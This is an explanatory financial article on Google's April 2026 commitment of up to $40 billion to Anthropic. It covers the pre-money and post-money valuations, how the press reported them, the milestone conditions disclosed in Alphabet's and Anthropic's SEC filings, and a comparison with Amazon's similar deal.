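# The terms of Google's $40 billion commitment to Anthropic

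## What Google and Anthropic announced in April 2026

On 24 April 2026, Anthropic, the American AI company that develops the Claude models, announced that Google would invest $10 billion in cash and a further $30 billion if Anthropic met certain performance targets. Most headlines gave the total as up to $40 billion. Some reports of the same investment named the investor as Alphabet, Google's publicly traded parent company.

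Google committed to pay $10 billion without performance conditions. The other $30 billion was conditional, and neither company said in April what the conditions were. Most of what outsiders know about the $30 billion comes from documents that Alphabet and Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator over the next seven months.

### Investor, supplier and competitor

Dario Amodei, a former AI researcher at Google, founded Anthropic in 2021 with a group of people who had left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Google's first known investment came to light in February 2023, but reports of its size differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) put it at almost $400 million, while Fortune (2023), citing the Financial Times, gave $300 million for a stake of roughly 10%. The companies declined to comment on the figure. Google later invested another $2 billion, according to Tech Newsday's *Google to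 invest up to $40B in Anthropic* (2026), and by April 2026 its total had passed $3 billion. Google then held about 14% of Anthropic, according to a New York Times figure cited in The Decoder's *Google pours up to $40 billion into ChatGPT rival Anthropic*. The new $10 billion alone was about three times Google's total previous investment.

Google also sells Anthropic computing power. Training and running large AI models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and rents them out through its cloud business. In October 2025 the two companies were discussing a cloud deal worth "high tens of billions of dollars", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Google in Talks on Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Deal* (2025). On 6 April 2026, less than three weeks before the investment news, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and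 the chipmaker Broadcom for TPU capacity starting in 2027. The agreement covers several gigawatts, a measure of the electricity the data centres will draw. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, called it the company's largest computing commitment so far.

In the same release, Anthropic described Amazon as its primary cloud provider. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Google Cloud customers can also buy access to Claude there.

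Google also competes with Anthropic, selling its own AI models, called Gemini, to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers. When Anthropic later prepared to sell shares to the public, it listed Google, Amazon and Microsoft as both cloud providers and competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

Anthropic needed computing capacity quickly. Its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year, had passed $30 billion in April 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Google had chips to rent and, as a shareholder, would gain from Anthropic's growth even where Claude took business from Gemini. Some of the money Google invests may come back to it as payment for computing. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* describes this pattern as an "AI financing circle".

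### Some financing terms

A few words recur in every account of the deal.

- A share is one unit of ownership in a company.
- A funding round is an occasion on which a private company raises money from a group of investors, usually by selling them new shares at an agreed price.
- Preferred stock is a kind of share whose holders usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders do if someone buys the company or it closes down.
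- A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms.
- A tranche is one part of a larger sum, which the investor pays separately and on its own conditions.
- A milestone is a result that the contract names, such as a level of revenue, and that makes a tranche payable. The press called these "performance targets".

Anthropic's own history has examples of nearly all of these. In February 2026, it raised $30 billion in its Series G funding round, which the Singaporean investment fund GIC led with the investment firm Coatue (GIC, 2026).

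Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, all through convertible notes. Some of those notes converted to preferred stock in early 2026. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had marked up the value of its holdings because of this conversion and the Series G round. The markup came to $12.3 billion in a single quarter. Nobody said in April whether Google would also invest through notes or would buy shares. The difference matters because a noteholder has a claim to repayment if the company does badly, and can end up with valuable shares if it does well.

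### The terms as Anthropic gave them

The earliest report is Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), which carries a time of 3:50 p.m. UTC on Friday 24 April. Bloomberg attributed the terms to Anthropic, and they were these:

- Google was committing to invest $10 billion "now in cash".
- It would do so at a valuation of $350 billion, the value that investors had put on Anthropic in the February round before counting the money raised in it (the pre-money valuation).
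- Google would invest another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets.
- Google would support a significant expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity.

The last item, support for computing capacity, is the vaguest, and news organisations understood it differently. Bloomberg listed it as something Google would do in addition to investing. A later Reuters report by Sophia and Kachwala instead described the expansion of capacity as the purpose of the $10 billion. Business Today's *Google to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, may add $30 billion more* (2026) also said the funding would help Anthropic expand, but it quoted Bloomberg on a separate undertaking by Google Cloud to provide five gigawatts of capacity over five years. That detail favours Bloomberg's version, so Google was probably promising both to invest money and to supply computing power, a commercial service for which Anthropic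 pays.

### Who confirmed what

Reuters published at least two versions of the story that day. In the earlier one, which Cyprus Mail (2026) carried, Reuters credited everything to Bloomberg and said that neither Anthropic nor Google had immediately responded to its questions. In the later one, by Sophia and Kachwala, it credited the terms to Anthropic. Gulf Today (2026) reported that an Anthropic representative also confirmed to Agence France-Presse the initial $10 billion and the $30 billion that would depend on performance milestones.

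Axios also wrote that it had confirmed Bloomberg's reporting, but only in a sentence about the expansion of the computing agreement between Anthropic, Broadcom and Google. It gave the $10 billion and the $350 billion valuation in the sentence before, without attribution.

Google said much less than Anthropic. Anthropic described the terms to the payments news site PYMNTS, and Google confirmed Bloomberg's report when PYMNTS contacted it. That confirmation, in PYMNTS's *Google Doubles Down on Anthropic With New $40 Billion Investment*, is the only statement from Google found in the coverage. It shows that both companies stood behind the terms as Bloomberg had reported them.

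PYMNTS also wrote that Google "invested" the $10 billion on that Friday, while Bloomberg wrote that Google was "committing to invest" it. Bloomberg's wording is the safer guide to when the money moved, because a company can commit to a payment well before making it. The PYMNTS headline and opening sentence also put the investment at $40 billion without qualification, which is four times what Google had firmly promised.

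Neither company appears to have published a release of its own. Anthropic News Monitor (2026), an independent page that lists the company's posts by date, has two entries for 24 April, one about election safeguards and the other about a partnership with the Japanese technology company NEC. The monitor is weak evidence on its own because it is incomplete (it omits Anthropic's February announcement of its Series G round, for instance). But Anthropic's own list of news posts, as it stood around 18 May, went back to 24 April and also had no entry on a Google investment. Reuters, Axios and PYMNTS cite no release from Google.

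Anthropic published a release about its computing agreement with Google and Broadcom on 6 April 2026, and another on 20 April about its expanded deal with Amazon, which included a new investment. There is no equivalent release for Google's $40 billion commitment, so the terms announced in April are known only from journalists' reports. Small differences between those reports, such as "committing" in one and "invested" in another, can't be checked against an original text.

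### What the companies left open

Anthropic did not name the performance targets or give a deadline for meeting them. The targets could have been revenue, computing capacity bought from Google, technical results or some mixture, so readers in April could not judge how hard they were to reach. A promise of $30 billion that lapses after one year is worth much less to the company than one that stays open for five, particularly if the targets are demanding.

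The announcement also did not give the price of the later shares. The $350 billion valuation applied to the first $10 billion, and nothing in the reports indicates that it applies to the rest. This was a large omission because Anthropic's value was rising fast. Reuters cited media reports that venture capital firms had already offered to invest at valuations of as much as $800 billion. At that valuation, $30 billion buys fewer than half as many shares as it does at $350 billion. Depending on the price, the conditional investment could be a bargain for Google or an ordinary purchase at the market price.

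Bloomberg described the first $10 billion as "in cash" but did not say whether the other $30 billion would be too. No report stated whether Google would receive ordinary shares, preferred stock or convertible notes in return for either sum. It was also unclear whether Anthropic could earn the $30 billion in parts or only in full.

Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report that US law requires of companies with publicly traded shares, came out within a week of the announcement, on 30 April, and covers the three months to 31 March. In the notes to its accounts, Alphabet disclosed a $10.0 billion commitment to "a future private investment", plus $30.0 billion that depended on operational and financial milestones through 2030. Google would pay the conditional part in several tranches, as notes or shares. Alphabet did not name the company, but it is a very safe inference that it was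 Anthropic, because the two amounts match Anthropic's exactly and Anthropic later described a financing agreement with Google from March 2026. If so, the deal was in place at least three weeks before the public heard of it. Alphabet updated these figures in its reports for the quarters ending 30 June and 30 September.

Anthropic's disclosures took longer. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company must file before it can sell shares to the public. It filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October with 33 exhibits, including its financing agreements with Google. Rijo (2026) reported the same day, in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, that Anthropic had blacked out parts of those agreements, including the revenue targets tied to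 Google's funding. Anthropic then revised the registration statement several times, filing *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.

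## The valuation: why reports gave both $350 billion and $380 billion

Both figures come from Anthropic's Series G round of February 2026, in which investors put in $30 billion at a valuation of $350 billion before the investment and $380 billion after it. Bloomberg reported that Google was buying at the same price in the April deal. Either figure was therefore correct if the report made clear whether it included the $30 billion. Many reports did not, and at least one site labeled its figure incorrectly.

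### Pre-money and post-money valuation

A private company's shares do not trade on an exchange, so people usually value it by what investors paid in its latest funding round. The pre-money valuation is the value they put on the company before adding the new money. The post-money valuation includes that money, which by then belongs to the company:

> post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

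The new investors' share of the company depends on the post-money figure:

> new stake = investment ÷ post-money valuation

Series G added $30 billion to a $350 billion valuation, bringing it to $380 billion. The investors together got 30 ÷ 380, or about 7.9% of the company. Dividing by $350 billion instead would give 8.6%, which is too high because it leaves the new shares out of the total.

The figure that circulated in February was $380 billion. GIC, one of the lead investors, called it "post-money", and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) described it as a valuation "including the money raised". The headline of Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) had no such label. Anyone who looked up Anthropic's value in April would most easily have found $380 billion, and would have had to know about the $30 billion and subtract it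 to get $350 billion.

Both valuations use the same price per share, and they differ only in whether they include the shares sold in February. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page from a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists the main Series G shares at $259.14 each. Dividing the valuations by that price gives about 1.35 billion shares for $350 billion and about 1.47 billion for $380 billion. These counts probably include options and other shares promised to employees, which investors normally count.

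A company's valuation can therefore rise while its share price stays the same. Four days before the Google news, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic. If Amazon and Google both paid $259.14 a share, Anthropic's valuation would rise from $380 billion to $385 billion and then to $395 billion.

Comparisons over several years can mislead for the same reason. The Next Web compared the $350 billion with a valuation of about $5 billion when Google first invested in 2023, and called it a 70-fold increase. But the share prices that Forge lists rose only about 23-fold, from $11.23 in May 2023 to $259.14 in February 2026. The rest of the valuation's growth came from new shares.

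### How the reports described Google's price

Bloomberg gave the fullest description on 24 April, reporting that Google would invest at a $350 billion valuation, the same as in February's round, "not including the recent money raised". The "recent money" must be the $30 billion raised in February, although Google's own $10 billion was more recent. Bloomberg had reported that the February round valued Anthropic at $380 billion with the new money included, and subtracting the $30 billion gives $350 billion.

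Some outlets kept the qualification. 9to5Google's *Google investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, the company behind Claude* quoted Bloomberg's sentence in full. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Draws Google’s $40B Bet in Latest AI Megadeal*, paraphrased it, writing that the figure matched February's valuation "before the latest money is counted". That is correct if "latest" means February's money, but a reader could easily take it to mean Google's.

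More outlets left out the "pre-money" label. Axios gave only a "$350 billion valuation". Business Today called the figure "in line with" the February round, and the Miami Herald's *Alphabet to invest $40 billion in thriving AI company* described it as matching Anthropic's valuation in that round. These descriptions are accurate, but they would have puzzled a reader who remembered $380 billion from February.

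Quartz also left out the qualification and applied the $350 billion valuation to the whole investment of up to $40 billion, whereas Bloomberg applied it only to the first $10 billion.

The Reuters story, which ran in The Star as *Google to invest up to $40 billion in AI rival Anthropic* (2026) and in The News as *Google to invest up to $40bn in AI rival Anthropic* (2026), gives $350 billion for Google's investment and, a few paragraphs later, $380 billion "post-money" for the February round. This is accurate, but a reader who didn't know the term "post-money" could conclude that Anthropic had lost $30 billion in value in ten weeks. The Next Web also printed both figures, without explaining how they fit together.

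At least three outlets gave $380 billion as the price of Google's own investment:

- The Decoder wrote that the first $10 billion was based on Anthropic's "current $380 billion valuation". It credited Bloomberg, which had reported $350 billion.
- The Free Press Journal's *Google To Infuse $40 Billion Into Anthropic In Major AI Infrastructure Push* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency IANS, had Google investing $10 billion at Anthropic's "latest valuation of $380 billion".
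- Eastern Mirror, a newspaper in north-eastern India, ran almost the same text as The Free Press Journal, so the two count as one source.

The words "current" and "latest" show that these writers meant the valuation Anthropic already had, and they assumed Google's deal used it too. They may have started from a report that gave no number, such as the one in which PYMNTS wrote that Google had invested "at Anthropic's current valuation", and looked the number up. A search for that valuation would have found $380 billion. This is a guess, since none of the three explained where the figure came from.

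The $380 billion figure is nearly right as a description of the price, though it is not what Anthropic said. At February's share price, Anthropic was worth $380 billion immediately before the April investments, so an investor who came in at a $380 billion valuation before the new money would also pay $259.14 a share.

Doolpa's *Google Commits Up to $40B to Anthropic* (2026) gave the right number but made the more serious mistake of calling the $350 billion a "post-money valuation", which would mean it already included Google's $10 billion. Anthropic would then have been worth only $340 billion just before Google invested, $40 billion less than in February.

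### What the first $10 billion buys

The size of Google's new stake depends on what the $350 billion refers to. On Bloomberg's description, Google pays the Series G price. Amazon's $5 billion came at the same valuation, according to Business Today and Quartz, so its shares belong in the total too. The new stake is then

> 10 ÷ (350 + 30 + 5 + 10) = 10 ÷ 395 = 2.53%

Counting shares gives the same result. At $259.14 each, $10 billion buys about 38.6 million of the roughly 1.52 billion shares that will exist once Amazon and Google have both bought theirs.

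The table compares this with two other readings of the $350 billion. Both leave out Amazon's money and base their share prices on the 1.47 billion shares that existed after Series G.

| What the $350 billion means | Calculation | Google's new stake | Implied price per share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's value before February's $30 billion | 10 ÷ 395 | 2.53% | $259.14 |
| A fresh value for the whole company in April, before Google's money | 10 ÷ 360 | 2.78% | about $239 |
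| A value that already includes Google's $10 billion | 10 ÷ 350 | 2.86% | about $232 |

Google's stake differs by only a third of a percentage point between the versions, but the implied share prices are a good reason to trust Bloomberg's. Under either alternative, Google would have paid 8% to 11% less per share than the February investors, even though Anthropic's run-rate revenue had more than doubled since then. No report of the deal mentioned a price cut.

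These percentages cover only the new shares. Google already held about 14% of Anthropic, and that stake shrinks slightly as a percentage whenever Anthropic issues shares to someone else.

The 2.53% calculation also assumes that Anthropic issued no other new shares around the same time, and it leaves out convertible notes. The notes could matter quite a lot, because a holder whose note converts at an old, low price gets many shares for little money, which reduces everyone else's percentage. Forge's figures for Series G seem to show this happening. Nearly all of the $30 billion went toward shares at $259.14 each, but about $278 million went toward shares at $20.93, roughly twelve times as many as it would have bought at the full price. Forge does not explain the low price, but converted notes are the most likely reason, since new investors are unlikely to have been given such a discount.

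Forge also lists about 163 million shares at $20.93 and $50.48 in the Series H round of May 2026. If all of those shares came from notes outstanding in April, and the $380 billion valuation ignored them, Google's 38.6 million shares would be about 2.29% of the company instead of 2.53%. The true effect was probably smaller, because some of those shares seem to have been counted already. Series H added about 264 million shares, but the total implied by the valuation and the main share price rose by only about 172 million between the two rounds.

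Actual share counts from Anthropic's prospectus would be better than these estimates, but the counts in its offering summary don't help much because they describe the company after its public offering in November. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) gives the summary's totals as 13.1 billion shares outstanding after the offering, or 15.9 billion with options and stock promised to employees. Forge's prices imply only about 1.6 billion shares in May. The offering added about 0.8 billion, far too few to explain the gap.

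Anthropic most likely split its stock between February and the IPO, replacing each share with several cheaper ones, so the offering price of $83 a share can't be compared directly with February's $259.14. Despite the lower share price, the offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

Forge's list also doesn't show what Google paid. It has no class of shares sold after February at $259.14, so the 2.53% is based on the terms Anthropic announced, not on a confirmed holding.

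### Why Anthropic sold at February's price in April

By late April, February's price looked low beside the reported venture capital offers at valuations of up to $800 billion. Miami Herald, citing TechCrunch, reported that investors were eager to put money in at $800 billion or more, and concluded that Google was buying at a significant discount. The Next Web reported an implied valuation of $1 trillion on secondary markets, where existing shareholders sell to other investors.

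These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The reports do not name the investors or give the amounts they offered, and investors can be eager to invest without making a binding offer. Secondary sales are often small, and buyers who can't get shares from the company may pay a high price for a few. That doesn't mean anyone would have bought $10 billion worth at the same price.

An $800 billion valuation was plausible, though. In February, Anthropic's $380 billion valuation was about 27 times its run-rate revenue of $14 billion. By April, run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, and the same multiple would have valued the company at a little over $800 billion. In May, about five weeks after the Google news, Series H investors paid $589.01 a share. At that price, $10 billion worth of shares bought at $259.14 would have been worth about $22.7 billion.

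So Anthropic probably gave up a lot by selling at the old price. If it could have raised Google's $10 billion at a pre-money valuation of $800 billion, it would have sold 1.23% of the company (10 ÷ 810), about half the stake Google was due to get.

Neither company gave a reason for the price in the April coverage. The best explanation is that they had agreed on it earlier. Their financing agreement dates from March 2026, when the Series G price was only weeks old and the obvious one to use. Anthropic was settling other large financing contracts at about that time. Rijo found that Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom, under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion in notes in place of cash rent for chips, took effect on 31 March. If Google's price was also fixed in March, it was set before at least some of the growth that made it look low when the deal was announced in April.

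The March date is on record, but the rest of this explanation is inference. A contract signed in March did not necessarily set the price then, and Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in the agreements it filed. The reports do not give the exact date of the $800 billion offers. If Anthropic already had them when it signed with Google, an early agreement would not explain why it turned down a higher price.

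Amazon got the same valuation for its $5 billion investment. Amazon and Anthropic may also have settled that price in March, but the April reports give no earlier date for it. Anthropic may instead have offered February's price to both of its big cloud suppliers as a matter of policy.

Anthropic may have accepted a lower share price to get computing capacity sooner or on better terms. Both deals came with up to five gigawatts of capacity, which Anthropic badly needed and venture capital firms could not supply. The Miami Herald described the Google deal as being about computing as much as capital, which fits this explanation. But none of the April reports quotes anyone at Anthropic or Google linking the share price to the supply of chips. Testing the explanation would require knowing what Anthropic pays for the capacity and whether a customer that sold Google no shares would pay more.

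Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that current and former Google employees described top executives as anxious about falling behind in AI coding, where Anthropic was strong. An anxious buyer will often pay more, which makes the low price harder to explain. Anthropic may have accepted a low price on the first $10 billion, which it was sure to get, in return for the chance of another $30 billion. Without knowing the price of that conditional funding, nobody outside the two companies could judge in April whether the whole package was cheap.

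## What Google promised and on what conditions

Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic. It owed the first $10 billion regardless of how Anthropic performed. It owed the other $30 billion only if Anthropic met its milestones and asked for the money, so Google might never pay that part.

### Commitments, conditions and options

When an investor tells a company that it will put in money, it may be making any of these promises:

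- **A firm commitment.** The investor has to pay. If it signs in March to buy $10 million of shares in April, it still owes the $10 million if it has second thoughts.
- **A conditional obligation.** The investor has to pay if something else happens first. It might agree to put in another $30 million once the company's sales pass $100 million over twelve months. At $99 million it owes nothing, and at $101 million it can't refuse.
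- **A right to invest, or option.** The investor may pay but doesn't have to. It might be free to buy $10 million of shares when the company goes public, and will probably do so only if the price looks attractive.

A company can plan its spending around a firm commitment, or around a conditional obligation if it is confident of meeting the condition. It can't rely on an option, because the investor is most likely to let it lapse when the company is doing badly and needs the money.

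Google's $10 billion commitment was firm in the sense that it did not depend on Anthropic's performance. But even firm contracts to buy shares usually excuse the investor if, for example, a regulator blocks the sale or the company has misstated its accounts.

Bloomberg's April report, a brief summary of a long contract, made the terms sound like a firm commitment followed by a conditional obligation. It did not specify whether Google could still decline after Anthropic had hit the targets.

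### The deal in Alphabet's first-quarter report

Alphabet's first-quarter report lists $40.7 billion in future funding commitments as of 31 March 2026, more than three weeks before the announcement, up from $1.1 billion three months earlier. These commitments are to companies that Alphabet has a financial interest in but does not direct. The deal with Anthropic accounted for $40.0 billion of the new total. Alphabet called the first $10.0 billion a "capital commitment" and tied the rest to "specified operational and financial milestones".

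In another note, Alphabet said the $30 billion would take the form of "notes receivable or equity", meaning loans to Anthropic or shares in it. This detail, the 2030 deadline and the division into tranches answered several questions left open in April.

The same report supports the March date that Anthropic later gave for the agreement. Alphabet classes the conditional funding as an equity derivative. Alphabet had no equity derivatives at the end of 2025 and $30.0 billion of them on 31 March, so the two companies must have signed between those dates.

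Google had not yet paid. Alphabet spent $906 million on securities of private companies in the first quarter, less than a tenth of what it owed under this agreement.

Alphabet left Anthropic's name out of its other filings too. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its business partners filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that year, and found that Alphabet referred only to "a private company".

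The identification is still secure, because more than the sums and dates match. Alphabet's milestones run "through 2030", and Anthropic can request money from Google until December 2030. The conditional sum later fell to $20 billion in both companies' filings. If Alphabet had meant another company, Google would have had to sign a second deal in the same few weeks, with the same amounts and final year, and then change it in the same way.

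Cape Fear Advisors suggest that the omission may reflect how small Anthropic's contract is relative to Alphabet's revenue. Among seven of Anthropic's suppliers, the ones that named it were mostly those for which its orders equaled 39% of revenue or more. Anthropic's cloud contract with Google is worth only about 4% of Alphabet's revenue a year. The pattern is suggestive at best, because the sample is very small and Amazon names Anthropic even though Anthropic's orders equal only about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue.

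### Who can require a payment

Alphabet's description of the $30 billion leaves it unclear whether Google must invest the money. The term "forward funding commitments" suggests that it must, but Alphabet also writes that these commitments include "rights to participate in future capital funding", which suggests that Google may choose.

Anthropic can request Google's conditional financing through December 2030 if it meets the conditions, but it does not have to request any. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Google terms, based on the prospectus. When Anthropic filed to go public, it attached five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, which are among exhibits 4.1 to 4.7.

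The arrangement therefore works much like a credit line. Anthropic decides whether and when to ask for the money, and Google must provide it if the conditions are met. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) calls it a "financing facility", the usual term for such an arrangement.

Alphabet's accounts also suggest that Google has more than an option to invest the $30 billion. Alphabet included the full amount when it calculated the most it could lose on investments of this type. If Google were free to refuse, it couldn't be made to lose money it had not yet invested, so Alphabet would have had little reason to count the $30 billion.

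The "rights to participate" probably refer to Google's right to receive notes or shares for each payment it has to make. That right could be worth a great deal if Anthropic's value has risen and the price is favourable. But in Zinner's account, Anthropic requests the money, and nothing there suggests that Google can make Anthropic take it.

Google has some control over the timing. Zinner reports that it can defer funding tied to the revenue targets. Rijo, who went through the filed contracts, writes that Google "can tie $30bn of funding to revenue targets". The word "can" in both accounts suggests that the targets protect Google and that it may choose not to enforce them. If so, Google's obligation becomes closer to an option when Anthropic misses a target, because Google can either wait or pay anyway.

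Deferring a payment is milder than cancelling it, at least in the early years. But if Google deferred a payment in 2030 and Anthropic was still short of the target in December, Anthropic might never receive the money. Neither account explains whether a deferral also extends the deadline.

By the definitions above, the $10 billion was a firm commitment and the $30 billion was a conditional obligation that Anthropic could choose not to use. Google also had a separate option to buy shares at Anthropic's public offering. This option did not add to the $40 billion, because any purchase would reduce the conditional funding by the same amount.

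### What the milestones measure

Alphabet mentioned "operational and financial" milestones but did not describe them. According to Zinner, Anthropic's access to the money depends on conditions under "certain third-party compute agreements" and on targets for its revenue over the preceding twelve months. Presumably the compute conditions are the operational milestones and the revenue targets are the financial ones.

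The condition about third-party compute agreements is the less clear of the two. It probably concerns chips or data centres supplied by a company other than Anthropic or Google. Broadcom is an obvious candidate, since it finances Anthropic's chip rent and took part in the April computing deal with Google. Rijo reports that Broadcom's financing agreement defines a "Breach Period", during which Anthropic pays 13% interest on new notes instead of 9%. Google might want to withhold money during such a period, but this is a guess.

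The revenue condition uses the revenue that Anthropic actually earned over the previous twelve months, whereas the figures Anthropic announces are usually run rates. Because Anthropic is growing so fast, the twelve-month figure is much lower, as it includes months when the business was a fraction of its present size.

The two measures can differ widely. In its Series H announcement, Anthropic (2026) put its run-rate revenue at more than $47 billion in May, but its actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes. Its revenue for the second half of 2025 was probably no more than $4.5 billion, since its run rate had reached only about $9 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic therefore earned at most about $21 billion in the twelve months to June, less than half its run rate.

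| Date | Annual pace of sales | Revenue over the preceding twelve months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of June 2026 | over $47 billion (run rate in May) | $16.3 billion to $20.8 billion |
| End of September 2026 | about $68 billion (third quarter × 4) | $33.2 billion to $35.5 billion |

The twelve-month ranges are estimates. The lower figure in each counts only 2026 revenue, and the upper figure adds the most that Anthropic is likely to have earned in the relevant months of 2025. By the contract's measure, Anthropic would have been well short of a $30 billion target in June, even though its run rate had passed $30 billion by early April.

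The targets concern sales, and neither Zinner nor Rijo mentions a profit target. Anthropic can grow without making money. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo attributes the loss to about $5 billion of spending on short-term computing capacity. A revenue target would include the sales this capacity made possible without subtracting its cost.

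A revenue condition also gives Google some protection against putting more money into a failing company. But if Anthropic's sales fell, Google could withhold the revenue-linked funding when Anthropic needed money more urgently and would find it harder to raise elsewhere.

### Why the targets are secret

Besides the revenue targets, Anthropic redacted the prices of some chips and the amounts of capacity that trigger Amazon's funding, Rijo reports. Each redaction cites Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K.

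Regulation S-K is the SEC's rulebook for the parts of a company's filings that are not financial statements. Item 601 lists the documents that a company must attach, and paragraph (b)(10) covers important contracts. Subparagraph (iv) lets the company black out information that it treats as private or confidential and that is not material. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

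Until 2019, companies generally had to apply to the SEC before keeping such passages secret. Now they decide for themselves and mark where they have removed something. SEC staff can still ask for the full text and the company's reasons, and can object. Anthropic therefore made its own decision to black out the targets, and the SEC may or may not have reviewed it.

Anthropic would understandably treat the targets as confidential, since they might show competitors how fast it and Google expected its sales to grow. But investors would like to know that too, which makes it harder to argue that the targets are not material. Anthropic's best argument is probably that the sum is small for a company of its size. The remaining $20 billion of conditional funding is a little over 1% of the company's value in the public offering, about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic also told investors that the targets exist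 and that it has historically exceeded them. If it has exceeded them comfortably, the exact figures matter less.

### What Anthropic's revenue reveals about the targets

Zinner reports that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic has "historically exceeded" the targets. This is the best clue to how demanding they are, because any target that had already applied must have been lower than what Anthropic achieved. If the contract set one for the end of June 2026, it must have been below about $21 billion, since Anthropic had earned no more than that in the preceding twelve months.

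Because the agreement runs to the end of 2030, it might well require more revenue each year, and later targets could be much higher. We can infer little from Anthropic's record in 2026 about whether it would reach a target of, say, $200 billion in 2029.

Anthropic is in a strong position for the next year or so. It had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes, and about half of that came in the third quarter. If sales stayed at the third-quarter level, its twelve-month revenue would reach $68 billion by the end of June 2027. Google and Anthropic signed the contract when the run rate was between $14 billion, its level in February, and a little over $30 billion, its level in early April. They could have chosen a target above $68 billion for mid-2027, but it would have looked very ambitious in March, because it meant more than doubling even the higher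 figure in little over a year, on a measure that lags behind the run rate.

The contract may also define revenue in its own way. Sales through cloud providers' online marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and Google runs one of those marketplaces. Google might not want to count sales it helped to make. Excluding them would lower the revenue counted towards the targets, perhaps by a lot.

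As of 30 June, Anthropic had drawn nothing from the facility despite exceeding the revenue targets. It may not have asked for the money, the conditions about compute agreements may not have been met, or Google may have deferred the funding. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic didn't ask, since it had raised $65 billion in its Series H round only a month earlier and Google's offer stays open until 2030.

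### Whether the $40 billion included computing capacity

The April coverage led some readers to believe that part of Google's investment would be computing capacity. One widely copied story had the headline *Google to invest up to $40B in Anthropic in cash and compute*. Taken literally, the headline means that Google would let Anthropic use its chips in exchange for shares.

Suppliers sometimes finance customers this way. Rijo reports that Anthropic can use its notes to Broadcom only to cover chip rent and can never draw on them in cash. A headline about financing "in compute" would describe that agreement fairly well.

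The evidence suggests that Google is paying in cash. Bloomberg described the first payment as cash, and Alphabet's second-quarter report says the company spent $22.1 billion in cash on private companies' securities in the first half of the year, nearly all of it after March. Alphabet doesn't break the figure down by company, but it is large enough to include a $10 billion payment.

Anthropic also pays Google for computing capacity. According to Zinner, Anthropic must spend a minimum of about $114.5 billion with Google through July 2033, whether or not it uses all the capacity. Cape Fear Advisors, working from a later version of the prospectus, puts the minimum at about $121.3 billion. Either figure is roughly three times the $40 billion, so Google can't be providing the capacity free as part of its investment.

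Cash is also by far the most likely form of payment for the conditional $30 billion, though the evidence is a little weaker than for the first payment. Bloomberg used the words "in cash" only for the first payment, and Alphabet's phrase "notes receivable or equity" describes what Google will receive, not how it will pay. But Alphabet calls the money "capital funding", Zinner describes it as financing that Anthropic can request, and neither mentions paying in chips or cloud credits.

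The $40 billion refers only to the investment. The headline was probably shortened from Bloomberg's list, which put the investment and the computing capacity in a single sentence. The headline does fairly describe the wider relationship, because Anthropic can spend Google's cash on Google's chips, and some of its access to further cash depends on computing agreements.

### Amazon's similar deal

Anthropic's April deal with Amazon also combined an initial investment with a conditional one, but the conditions were different. Business Today reported that Amazon might invest another $20 billion over time, beyond its initial $5 billion.

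| Term | Google | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement signed | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Initial investment | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Conditional funding announced in April | up to $30 billion | up to $20 billion |
| Conditions | Anthropic's revenue over twelve months, and terms in third-party compute agreements | Milestones for computing capacity in Anthropic's contracts with Amazon |
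| How it is divided | several tranches | steps of $5 billion |
| Limit on the investor's ownership | 14.99% | 12% |

Amazon's conditions concern its own business with Anthropic. Each step of Amazon's funding becomes available when Anthropic reaches a further milestone for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements, according to Zinner. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon through April 2036. Google's revenue test is broader, because a sale to any customer may count towards it, including one that Anthropic serves with Amazon's chips.

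Anthropic blacked out the capacity figures, so outsiders can't tell how quickly it could unlock each $5 billion. It is also unclear what happens if Amazon is late in building the capacity. Anthropic might miss a milestone through no fault of its own, and would then have to wait for both the chips and the money.

Google's facility closes in December 2030. Neither Zinner nor EconoTimes gives a closing date for Amazon's. The spending agreement runs until 2036, so the capacity milestones could fall well after Google's deadline.

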